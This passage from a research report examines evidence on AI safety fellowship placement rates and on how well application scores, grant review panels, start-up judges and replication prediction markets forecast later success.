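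Of the 101, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, excluding their camp projects. The researchers then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Arb Research estimated from this that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, and gave that range a 70% probability. Four of the 24 survey respondents called the camp pivotal, which suggests a higher rate, but if no other participants felt that way, the rate would be 1.6%.

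The assessment is more careful than most, but the firm was not completely independent of the camp. One of the firm's co-founders, Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp produced.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course was much bigger, offering places to 342 people at a cost of about £440 each. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates from their application forms that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. Two years later, BlueDot searched for each person online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on it roughly full-time. That is 36% of everyone offered a place, including those who never replied or may have dropped out. Since BlueDot would have missed anyone who left no trace online, its count is more likely to be too low than counts from programmes that rely on volunteers.

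A total of 105 people entered the field, but 85 of them had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot Impact believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. Those 20 are 6% of the people offered a place, close to the 8% that Arb Research found for AI Safety Camp using a different method. Both figures depend on judgements about what would have happened without the programmes, and BlueDot was judging its own course. The figures could also be too low, because some people who already planned to enter the field would have given up without them.

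ARENA, whose engineering course selects people with more technical experience, had 571 applications for its summer 2026 round, and 26 people completed it. All 26 answered a survey on the last day. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, six were in the middle of a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA says all six people with jobs had their offers before the course began, so 23% is not the course's placement rate. Two of the six hiring processes came about through the course. A survey on the last day can get everyone to reply, but it is too early to show how many people the course helped into jobs.

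The largest research training programme is SPAR, which matches aspiring researchers with mentors. Its parent organisation, Kairos, also supports university groups through Pathfinder. When announcing a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Kairos (2026) reported that around 80 people had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each match by hand. Kairos did not give the total number of participants in the announcement, but it said in a job advertisement that it had trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years. This suggests that about 8% moved into such roles. The figure is very rough and will probably rise, since many participants are students or finished recently.

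ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows, but its *Alumni outcomes* page gives no placement rate. The page has 12 testimonials and names 27 alumni working to reduce AI risks. Those 27 are less than 14% of all fellows, but ERA presents the list as a selection, so the real placement rate is surely higher. Such lists also go out of date. This one places an alumna at GovAI, while a profile further up the page gives her employer as Microsoft.

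### Why the rates can't simply be compared

MATS's 78% and BlueDot's 36% can't be directly compared as measures of program quality because the programs admit different people. MATS chooses a small number of strong applicants, many of whom are already committed to the field, while BlueDot's course accepted three-quarters of its applicants. Participants' starting points also matter at ARENA, where eight of the 26 people in the latest group came straight from AI safety work or another fellowship.

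Definitions of success also vary widely. AI Safety Camp's success rate was 71% if success means working in AI safety or having a side project in it, 21% if it means a first publication, and 8% if it means a plausible change of career. Programmes also disagree about which jobs belong in the field. MATS let its alumni choose their own label, and one who worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic chose AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. Kairos makes the decision itself and counts only organisations it considers committed to AI safety. Clay found that 17 of 84 ERA fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Counting them as placed would credit ERA with a success when they may only have postponed their job search.

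Low response rates make the problem worse. The 71% for AI Safety Camp comes from 17 of 24 respondents, and with nine-tenths of participants missing, the true share could be anything from 7% to 97%. Most programmes don't publish the figures needed to work out such a range. Of the 17 that Laura Thomas-Walters checked for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. The highest figures tended to come with the least explanation. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, gave its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gave its 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters could find no definition, denominator or method for BlueDot's current claim that 25% of its graduates land "impactful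 roles" within six months.

People who run unsuccessful projects also have little reason to write about them, and evaluators may not want to either. Sempere kept most of his assessments private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Manifund gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to projects they like, which it calls regranting. Manifund's account of its grants, Jesse Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, covers only the grants he chose to discuss, so it isn't a full count. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described his views as low-confidence.

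His three favourites show what success can look like. Four regrantors gave $143,200 to a team studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The team then founded a research organisation, Timaeus, and raised $500,000 from another funder. Richardson thought this later funding would probably have come anyway, and that Manifund's main contribution was to get the team started several months sooner. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, received $37,000 and nearly doubled its subscribers to 51,000. The third grant helped pay for an updated guide to AI safety research, co-written by Gavin Leech. Richardson considered it worthwhile, though the new edition got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the original, and one of the regrantors who funded it was less enthusiastic. Because these three examples were chosen for having gone well, they can't show how often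 such grants succeed.

An unpublished evaluation may still be a good one. After Thomas-Walters published her audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, released an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme in detail several times and never released the findings. He also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. If he is right, the programmes that publish careful evaluations may not be typical.

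The job market has also changed since most of these people finished their programmes. In late 2024, MATS saw a gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of researchers who wanted them, and it found no clear case of an extension fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then joined one. When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to make an impact. By 2026, it thought they were taking about five to nine months. Kairos mainly credits participants' greater sense of urgency, but there are also more employers. Kairos itself grew from three staff to 12 during 2026 and was hiring for ten more roles. When alumni take jobs like these, a programme's placement rate partly reflects how much funders are spending on the field.

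Competition has grown as well. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. Nobody knows whether the number of jobs will grow as fast, so a placement rate from 2024 could be too low or too high for someone who starts a fellowship now.

The table lists the main published results. Percentages calculated from counts may differ slightly from the programmes' own rounding.

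| Programme | Outcome | Result | Sample | Response rate | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–19 | Grant did at least as well as expected | 48% | 23 of 28 grants | No survey; little information on 6 | Sempere |
| MATS, first four programmes | Alignment work, including independent research | 78% | 72 alumni | 46% | MATS |
| MATS extension, 2024 | Full-time AI safety work after five months | 61% | 18 of 36 fellows | 50% | MATS |
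| MATS, graduates before 2025 | Work directly in AI safety or security | 80% | Not given | Not given | MATS |
| Nine fellowships | Still working in AI safety | About 80% | 647 profiles | No survey; a third to half of alumni covered | Clay |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | Plausible change of career | 8% | 101 participants | No survey | Arb Research, for the organisers |
| AI Safety Camp, all camps | Called the camp pivotal | 17% | 24 participants | About 10% | Arb Research, for the organisers |
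| BlueDot course, 2022 | Roughly full-time AI safety work in 2024 | 36% | 342 people offered places | Web search of everyone; survey rate not given | BlueDot Impact |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Full-time AI safety job arranged by the last day | 23%, all arranged before the course | 26 participants | 100% | ARENA |
| SPAR and other Kairos programmes | Full-time role at a core AI safety organisation | About 80 people, or very roughly 8% | More than 1,000 people trained | No survey | Kairos |

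## Can selectors tell in advance which applicants will do best?

Fellowship selectors forecast how well each applicant will do, using test results, references and sometimes interviews that a funder doesn't see. They can probably screen out many weak applicants, but they seem poor at ranking the strong ones. It is hard to say how poor, because they rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

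### What did MATS applications predict?

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is an unsigned set of 31 analyses by MATS (2026), dated 10 May, which compares applications from several cohorts with what happened to the applicants later. It reads like an internal working document, and some of its summaries contradict its own tables.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. On the empirical research track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so went on to the "streams", each led by one or more mentors. The mentors made about 120 offers, so just over 5% of applicants got one.

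Those fellows had no performance ratings yet, so the tests of performance use earlier cohorts. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used a regression to measure how much of the variation in these ratings the application data could account for. The data included a coding test, education, a checklist of background knowledge and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record.

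| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | Expected from random predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | about 9% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | about 14% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | about 17% |

The summary gives the explained share as "at most ~25%", although two of the three results are higher. All three probably overstate how well the models would predict future applicants' performance, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to fit it. In a small group, a regression will appear to explain some of the variation even if the predictors are random numbers. The last column estimates how much random predictors would explain, assuming five predictors for the seventh cohort and nine for the others, as the description suggests. A standard correction for this effect reduces the three results to about zero, 23% and 12%.

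Even explaining 25% of the variance would be better than it sounds, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Mentor ratings are also noisy, because a generous mentor and a harsh one might rate the same fellow differently, and this limits how well anything could predict them. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression of a fellow and base all four ratings on it.

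The regression also left out mentors' rankings of applicants and the results of the interviews and work tests that, according to MATS, mentors often use before ranking. These may be the best information about applicants. The analysis therefore shows how well the application form predicted ratings, but not how well mentors can pick applicants. Mentors' ratings would be a questionable test of that anyway, because mentors would be rating people they had chosen.

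MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that CodeSignal's coding test predicted admission, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 in three cohorts. Among the fellows, however, the test's correlations with mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Combining the three gives about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

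MATS's newer scoring system did no better at predicting an outside test score. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly run one of the streams, gave some of its applicants an independently designed five-hour engineering test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two scores (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26) among the 87 people who completed the test. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

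Publications seem easier to predict. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, applications predicted which fellows would later publish, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78. In the two latest cohorts, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most, as one might expect. But one of the four cohorts had only 21 fellows, and a model with up to nine predictors could separate 21 people that well by chance.

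MATS learned little from references that it didn't already know. In the ninth cohort, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation about a third of a point higher out of ten, and those with a referee from academic AI about half a point lower. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having an AI safety referee added nothing to predictions that already included reviewers' scores.

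It is also unclear whether changes to the admissions process have produced better fellows. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports no clear jump, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts. But the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40% when MATS introduced some central review in the ninth cohort. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40, though more generous mentors could also explain it. Mentors may also raise their standards as they get used to strong fellows, so flat ratings don't prove that quality stayed the same.

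### Why a useful score can look useless

Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a fellowship admits the 5% with the highest scores. The average fellow would perform better than about 85% of applicants, so the score would be very useful. But if staff checked the correlation among fellows only, they would find it was about 0.2. This drop is due to range restriction, which means that fellows' scores are all high and close together, so the differences between them matter less relative to everything else that affects performance.

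If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the correlation among those admitted is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If r is 0.5, admitting the top 5% gives u = 0.37 and r′ = 0.5 × 0.37 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.14) = 0.21.

| Share of applicants admitted | Correlation among those admitted |
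|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.21 |

A programme would need data on about 190 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and MATS had 55 to 71 in each cohort. Finding no correlation among fellows therefore doesn't show whether the screening worked, because a useful score and a worthless one could both give that result.

Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the coding test's result, because the test was only one of several grounds for admission and plenty of people got in without a top score. But someone with a poor coding score needs some other strength to get in, so the weaker coders among the fellows will tend to be better at other things. This can push the correlation between coding scores and later performance to zero or below.

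There are signs that this happened at MATS. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Some strong coders probably got in despite weaker commitment, and some committed applicants despite weaker coding, since learning to code presumably doesn't make people care less about AI safety. If so, the coding test may still be useful for rejecting applicants who can't code well enough, even though it can't rank the rest.

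MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports how well the summer 2026 score predicted which applicants the streams would put on their ranked lists. On the empirical track, the AUC was 0.82 among all applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the streams. This drop seems to show range restriction directly, but the comparison is partly circular because most applicants with low scores never reached the streams, so no mentor could choose them. The 0.68 is a fairer figure, though it measures agreement with mentors and not how fellows went on to perform.

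### Student fellowships and research training

Student groups have run into the same problem. The effective altruism group at Yale runs an introductory fellowship, and for years it advised other groups to be selective. Then its organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in were becoming some of the group's most involved members. They compared applicants' interview scores, which ranged from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with how involved each fellow had become. Involvement ranged from dropping out and never coming back to becoming the group's president.

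McCurdy and Woodside, in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, reported correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 for four cohorts. Each cohort had about 15 fellows, so the confidence intervals are very wide, with the one for autumn 2019 running from −0.37 to 0.69. The correlation for all four cohorts combined is about −0.05, with a plausible range of about −0.3 to 0.2. A score with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants could produce that result.

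A commenter compared the analysis to a study of professional basketball players, whose height has little to do with how much they earn even though teams aren't wrong to prefer tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that there was less range restriction in the two spring cohorts because they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. That is true, but admitting 15 out of 22 would still reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.37, which is easy to miss in a group of 15.

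The organisers' better argument was that the interviews took a lot of time and could let in bias. They therefore wanted some evidence that the interviews helped, and after two years they had none. They decided to accept everyone who met a basic standard. This would also test their scores better, because applicants with low scores would now take part.

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics did a similar analysis after turning away about 60% of its applicants. Total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance, but they didn't predict involvement in the group. Interviews were better predictors than written applications. Ratings of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment, all taken from the written answers, didn't help predict overall performance.

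The LSE interview scores predicted how well fellows contributed, perhaps because the interviews and the fellowship's sessions were both group discussions. A task that resembles the real work should be a better guide than an essay about motivation. But the group's facilitators judged both the interviews and the later discussions, so some may have stuck to their first impressions. The sample was also small, and the organisers measured everything within a single term.

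*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) used far more data on a similar kind of selection. American MD-PhD programmes train doctors to become researchers over about eight years. Among 4,659 graduates, neither college grades nor medical school admission test scores predicted who would end up in a research-oriented workplace. At two universities, the study also looked at the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of essays, references and interviews. Those scores didn't help to predict which students would leave without both degrees (70 of 593 did), or how much the others would publish.

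Everyone in these data had won a place, and the researchers acknowledge that the committees' scores may have covered too narrow a range. But even when they compared students in the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores, they couldn't predict where the students would end up working, which makes the narrow range a less convincing explanation. The low scorers may have had other strengths that got them in, as at MATS.

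People's performance also depends on where they work. *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, a 2023 essay, argues that applications contain little information, that first impressions at conferences are even less reliable, and that someone who does badly in one job may do well in a similar one. A researcher who commented on it recalled being fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding a suitable area. These stories come from people who eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often selectors misjudge people.

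The essay's author also collected a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers in AI safety and compared the initial ratings of their promise with later ones. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

### How good are expert reviewers at picking grants?

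Research grants provide much larger samples. Expert panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give each proposal a percentile score, where lower is better, and the NIH funds proposals roughly in order of score. Two groups of researchers studied largely the same grants and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Li and Agha (2015), republished with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They found that grants with a peer-review score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held after controlling for the applicant's publications, previous grants, career stage and university, so the panels were doing more than rewarding impressive CVs.

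A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the scores had an AUC of only 0.54 for predicting which grants would get more citations than the median, and they accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

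Both findings can be true because a real difference in averages may be little help in predicting how individual grants will do. The grants in Li and Agha's data had an average of 291 citations each, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from the average is about 44 citations, which is much smaller than the usual gap between two grants. The drop is clear across more than 100,000 grants, but when two grants' scores are ten points apart, the one with the worse score will often get more citations.

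Fang and colleagues' narrower range of scores also lowers the correlation, but that doesn't make their result misleading. A funder deciding whether to have a panel at all needs to know how well a panel can judge the whole pool, but a funder deciding how much effort to put into ranking a shortlist needs to know how well scores predict outcomes within it. Fang and colleagues found that they barely did.

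Review scores are more useful to funders who care mostly about rare successes. Fang and colleagues' AUC gives the same weight to a landmark discovery as to a project that only just beat the median. Li and Agha found that panels were best at identifying exceptional work. A score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers each than grants with scores near 10, a gap as large as the average number per grant. Fang and colleagues likewise found that grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest.

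It isn't clear that a panel could do the same for AI safety field-building. NIH applicants usually have years of published work, and the panels judge projects in established fields. Someone asking for six months' salary to change career, or for money to start a hub in a new city, may have done nothing similar before. Hubs also have no measure of success as convenient as citations.

Li and Agha found no evidence that the panels helped to screen out little-cited work, beyond what reviewers could have learned from applicants' CVs. The weakest proposals weren't in the data, because the NIH had already rejected them, so this result doesn't show that reviewers are bad at spotting weak proposals. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50 but were still funded, presumably because NIH staff saw promise in them. These grants did better than their scores suggested, so some individual judgements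 added information that the panel had missed.

### Can judges pick successful start-ups?

New organisations are harder to judge than established scientists, and the evidence on business start-ups is mixed. The most discouraging result comes from Nigeria's YouWiN! competition, which gave 1,200 entrepreneurs grants averaging almost $50,000. Of 23,844 applicants, 6,000 passed a basic screen and were offered training, and 4,517 then submitted full business plans. Twenty judges with local business experience scored the plans, after training in which they marked samples and got feedback.

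McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* found that the judges' scores did not predict which businesses would still be operating three years later, or their employment, sales or profits. The differences they failed to predict were large. Among the winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile for profits earned 100 times as much as one at the 10th.

This is stronger evidence than the results from MATS or Yale, because it covers more than 2,000 firms with a wide range of scores. The organisers chose 720 of the winners at random from the semi-finalists, and the researchers also followed firms that won nothing, including some that had scored too low for the semi-final. But every firm had passed the first screen, so the study can't show whether that screen was any good.

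Statistical models didn't do much better. McKenzie and Sansone tried simple models based on traits like age and ability, then machine learning with 566 possible predictors. Even the best models typically identified only 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random guessing. According to a World Bank summary of the study, a short test of abstract reasoning often did as well on its own as the more complicated models.

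Other studies have found that judges have some skill. McKenzie and Sansone cite Scott, Shu and Lubynsky's work on start-ups and Fafchamps and Woodruff's study of a business-plan competition in Ghana. In Ghana, judges' evaluations and survey data both had some predictive power, and the two together predicted better than either alone. It isn't obvious why the Nigerian judges did worse. They saw only anonymous written plans and never met the applicants, but McKenzie and Sansone doubted that this was the main reason.

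A new AI safety organisation is much like these firms, because its success depends on a few people and on events nobody can foresee. Funders can usually speak to the founders and their references, which the Nigerian judges could not do. No one has tested whether this improves funders' forecasts in AI safety.

### Rejecting weak applicants is easier than ranking strong ones

The analysis of MATS applications recommends using scores as a minimum standard. Among applicants who reached the streams in summer 2026, mentors almost never ranked those scoring in the bottom 10 to 20%. Streams hardly ever ranked people the language model had advised them to reject, but only about 3% of the people it recommended made a ranked list. MATS calls ordering the applicants in the top fifth "largely guesswork".

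These results show that the scores matched mentors' judgments about who was weak, and those judgments could be wrong too. A minimum standard can also exclude applicants whom mentors would rank. Another 118 applicants reached the streams as late additions with low scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them. Fourteen more had failed the earlier stage but were training with a mentor who ran a separate admissions process. Eight of them ended up on a ranked list, mostly through that process.

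Mathematically, scores should be more useful for rejecting applicants than for choosing the best ones. The table shows what a fellowship could expect when looking for the best 5% of its applicants. It assumes that scores and later performance follow bell curves, and that scores predict performance equally well at every level.

| Correlation between score and performance | Share of the best applicants found by admitting the top 5% | Share of the best applicants lost by rejecting the bottom 30% |
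|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the fellowship could reject almost a third of its applicants and lose only 4% of the best ones. But if it admitted only the top scorers, it would miss three-quarters of the best. Rejecting low scorers works better than picking top scorers only if the scores have some predictive value. The Nigerian judges' scores may have had almost no predictive value, and McKenzie and Sansone did not find that the judges did poorly because they were better at spotting the worst plans than the best.

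This suggests that funders should spend enough time on each application to catch serious problems, but little on deciding whether the 20th-best applicant is better than the 21st. Fang and colleagues go further and suggest that the NIH could choose at random among the top 20% of proposals.

It also affects how large a programme a funder should pay for. Suppose again that scores correlate 0.5 with performance, and a fellowship doubles in size by admitting the top 10% of applicants instead of the top 5%. The original fellows would average 1.03 standard deviations above the typical applicant, and the extra ones 0.72. If the fellowship can find enough good mentors, the applicants it now narrowly rejects would probably do not much worse than those it admits.

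## How well do experts and prediction markets forecast research results?

Researchers correctly forecast whether a published finding will hold up when the experiment is repeated about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. They usually expect too many successes. Prediction markets in which they trade are only slightly more accurate, if at all, than the average of their individual forecasts.

These forecasts are a cleaner test of judgement than grantmakers' predictions, because many people answer the same question and someone other than the forecasters checks the result. The organisers also usually repeat every study on their list, including those everybody expects to fail, whereas a funder rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done.

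### How a replication market works

A replication repeats a published study with new data to see whether the result comes out the same. Before a market opens, the organisers choose one key finding from each paper and write down what will count as success. Usually the new effect must point in the same direction as the original one and have a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.)

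*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes how forecasting worked in four replication projects. Forecasters received links to the original papers and the plans for the replications. In a survey, they first gave the probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded contracts for about two weeks, using tokens that the organisers later converted into money. Each contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who thinks a finding has an 80% chance of replicating will expect to profit by buying at 0.60, and their purchase pushes the price up. The organisers treat the closing price as the market's probability.

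In a small market, a buyer might wait all day for a seller. The projects therefore used an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, and b controls how far each trade moves the price. In an invented market where b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, the price is 0.50. A trader who buys 40 "yes" contracts pays about 22 tokens and moves the price to about 0.60. The trader profits by about 18 tokens if the finding replicates and loses the 22 tokens if it doesn't.

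Traders have little money at stake. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each trader $50 to trade with and paid winnings as gift cards. They barred anyone helping to run the replications.

A survey averages everyone's probabilities without any trading. It is cheaper than a market, but forecasters can't react to one another, and the forecast of someone who has studied a paper closely gets the same weight as that of someone who has skimmed it. A third option is structured group discussion. In the repliCATS project, described in *repliCATS-SCORE*, participants judged each claim, discussed it in a group and then judged it again. The researchers tried 38 mathematical methods of combining the answers.

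### What happened in 103 replications

Gordon and colleagues pooled the results of the four projects, which covered psychology, economics and social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. They counted a price of 0.50 or more as a forecast of success. The markets were right about 75 of 103 findings (73%) and the surveys about 68 (66%).

| Forecast | Findings | Replicated | Failed to replicate |
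|---|---|---|---|
| Market: success | 72 | 47 | 25 |
| Market: failure | 31 | 3 | 28 |
| Survey: success | 81 | 48 | 33 |
| Survey: failure | 22 | 2 | 20 |

Because 53 of the findings failed to replicate, always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time. The markets did considerably better, but their forecasts of failure were much more reliable than their forecasts of success. Findings priced below 0.50 failed 90% of the time, while those priced higher replicated only 65% of the time.

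This lopsided result is partly due to traders' optimism. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. A finding had to look very weak before its price fell below 0.50, so the market's few forecasts of failure were mostly likely to be right. Traders may also have been less overoptimistic than they appear, because the replications in two of the projects were too small to detect every real effect. A few of the 25 "wrong" forecasts of success may therefore have been right about the original finding.

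The published averages and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, where always stating the base rate would score 0.25. Lowering every market price by 14 percentage points would have improved the markets' score to about 0.17. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 on their grant predictions, which also came true about half the time. Dozens of specialists with money at stake therefore did only slightly better than grantmakers who typically spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, though the questions were too different for the gap to show who had better judgement.

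A simple rule based on the original p-value sorted successes from failures as well as the markets did. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28% of the time. Those rates imply that predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would also have been right 75 times out of 103. The traders did add some information, since market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value rule did (0.46). But they could see the p-values too, so some of their apparent skill probably came from using them.

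### Do markets beat surveys?

Gordon and colleagues found that the markets had a smaller average absolute error than the surveys (0.384 versus 0.423), a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence for markets than it looks, because absolute error favors extreme forecasts. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating can expect an absolute error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not the extra confidence was justified.

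Two later projects found no clear difference between markets and surveys on the Brier score, which doesn't reward exaggeration. Chandrashekar and colleagues reported 0.22 for their markets and 0.24 for their surveys, and a market for online experiments scored 0.188, against 0.202 for the survey. Markets scored slightly better each time, so they may have a small real advantage.

Surveys can provide most of that advantage without a market. When Gordon and colleagues ignored the exact probabilities in the surveys and counted what share of forecasters expected each finding to replicate, the absolute error fell to 0.39, almost as low as the markets'. In the markets, about 65% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading, and trades after the first week added little.

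However, everyone in the survey data also traded, and people may think harder about a survey when they are about to bet on the same questions. If so, a survey on its own would do worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest testing this by randomising which comes first. Until someone does, the case for replacing markets with surveys rests partly on survey answers from people who also traded.

### Have forecasters improved?

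Charles Twardy, who led a much larger forecasting project called Replication Markets, thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible (Twardy, 2021). One of his reasons was that the four earlier projects had been one-off markets in which traders got no feedback to learn from.

Replication Markets and repliCATS were part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find faster ways of judging whether research is credible. The two teams forecast whether claims from 3,000 social science papers would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time, the same as the earlier markets, and repliCATS was right 68% of the time.

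These results are imprecise because they cover only 37 replications. An accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 86%, so we can't tell whether trading or discussion works better. Both methods are probably better than guessing, though, since guessing would rarely produce an AUC of 0.76 in a sample this size.

The New York Times (2026) gave a different sample size, reporting that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. The accuracy figure probably comes from the programme's announcement, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which gave success rates of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric". Those are the highest figures in the ranges that Mody and colleagues reported, although the announcement seems to have swapped the two teams. The source of the 132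 is less clear. The first round of a contest for automated forecasts also used 132 SCORE claims (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025), so the newspaper may have combined figures from two projects, or the team may have run a second comparison on a larger sample.

The medians are a better guide than the maximums because a funder has to choose a method before knowing the answers. If researchers try dozens of ways to combine forecasts and report the best one, luck will inflate the result.

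Other results from the same programme are less encouraging. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) found that human and machine predictions had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replication outcomes. The median includes automated systems, so it understates how well the better human methods did, but even the highest correlation was 0.47, lower than in the earlier markets.

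The 28 studies in Chandrashekar and colleagues' paper were classics of social psychology and decision research, some with thousands of citations. Traders expected 70% of them to replicate, and 57% did. The markets and the surveys each got 18 of the 28 right, two more than predicting success every time would have. The correlation between market price and outcome was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16. With so few studies, chance could easily explain the difference, so a funder who ran one round of a dozen projects could conclude by chance that markets were worthless or excellent.

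The table puts these results beside those of the four earlier projects.

| Studies | Number | Average market price | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2008 papers | 40 | 56% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 64% | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 63% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
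| Psychology classics | 28 | 70% | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Traders were too optimistic in four of the five projects. In the fifth, on *Science* and *Nature*, they predicted the overall success rate almost exactly and were better than in any other project at telling which findings would succeed. In economics, they would have done just as well by predicting that every finding would succeed.

Part of the forecasting error in all these projects may come from noise in the replication outcomes, which no forecaster could consistently predict. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested claims from 164 papers for SCORE and found that 49% replicated by the usual criterion. Using 13 criteria, they got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, concluded that one original study and one replication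 often contain too little information to settle whether a finding replicated.

### A market that chose which studies to repeat

In an ordinary prediction market, the prices don't affect what happens next, but a funder would want to use them to make decisions. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They opened a market on 41 online experiments from a leading scientific journal and told the 162 traders in advance that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17.

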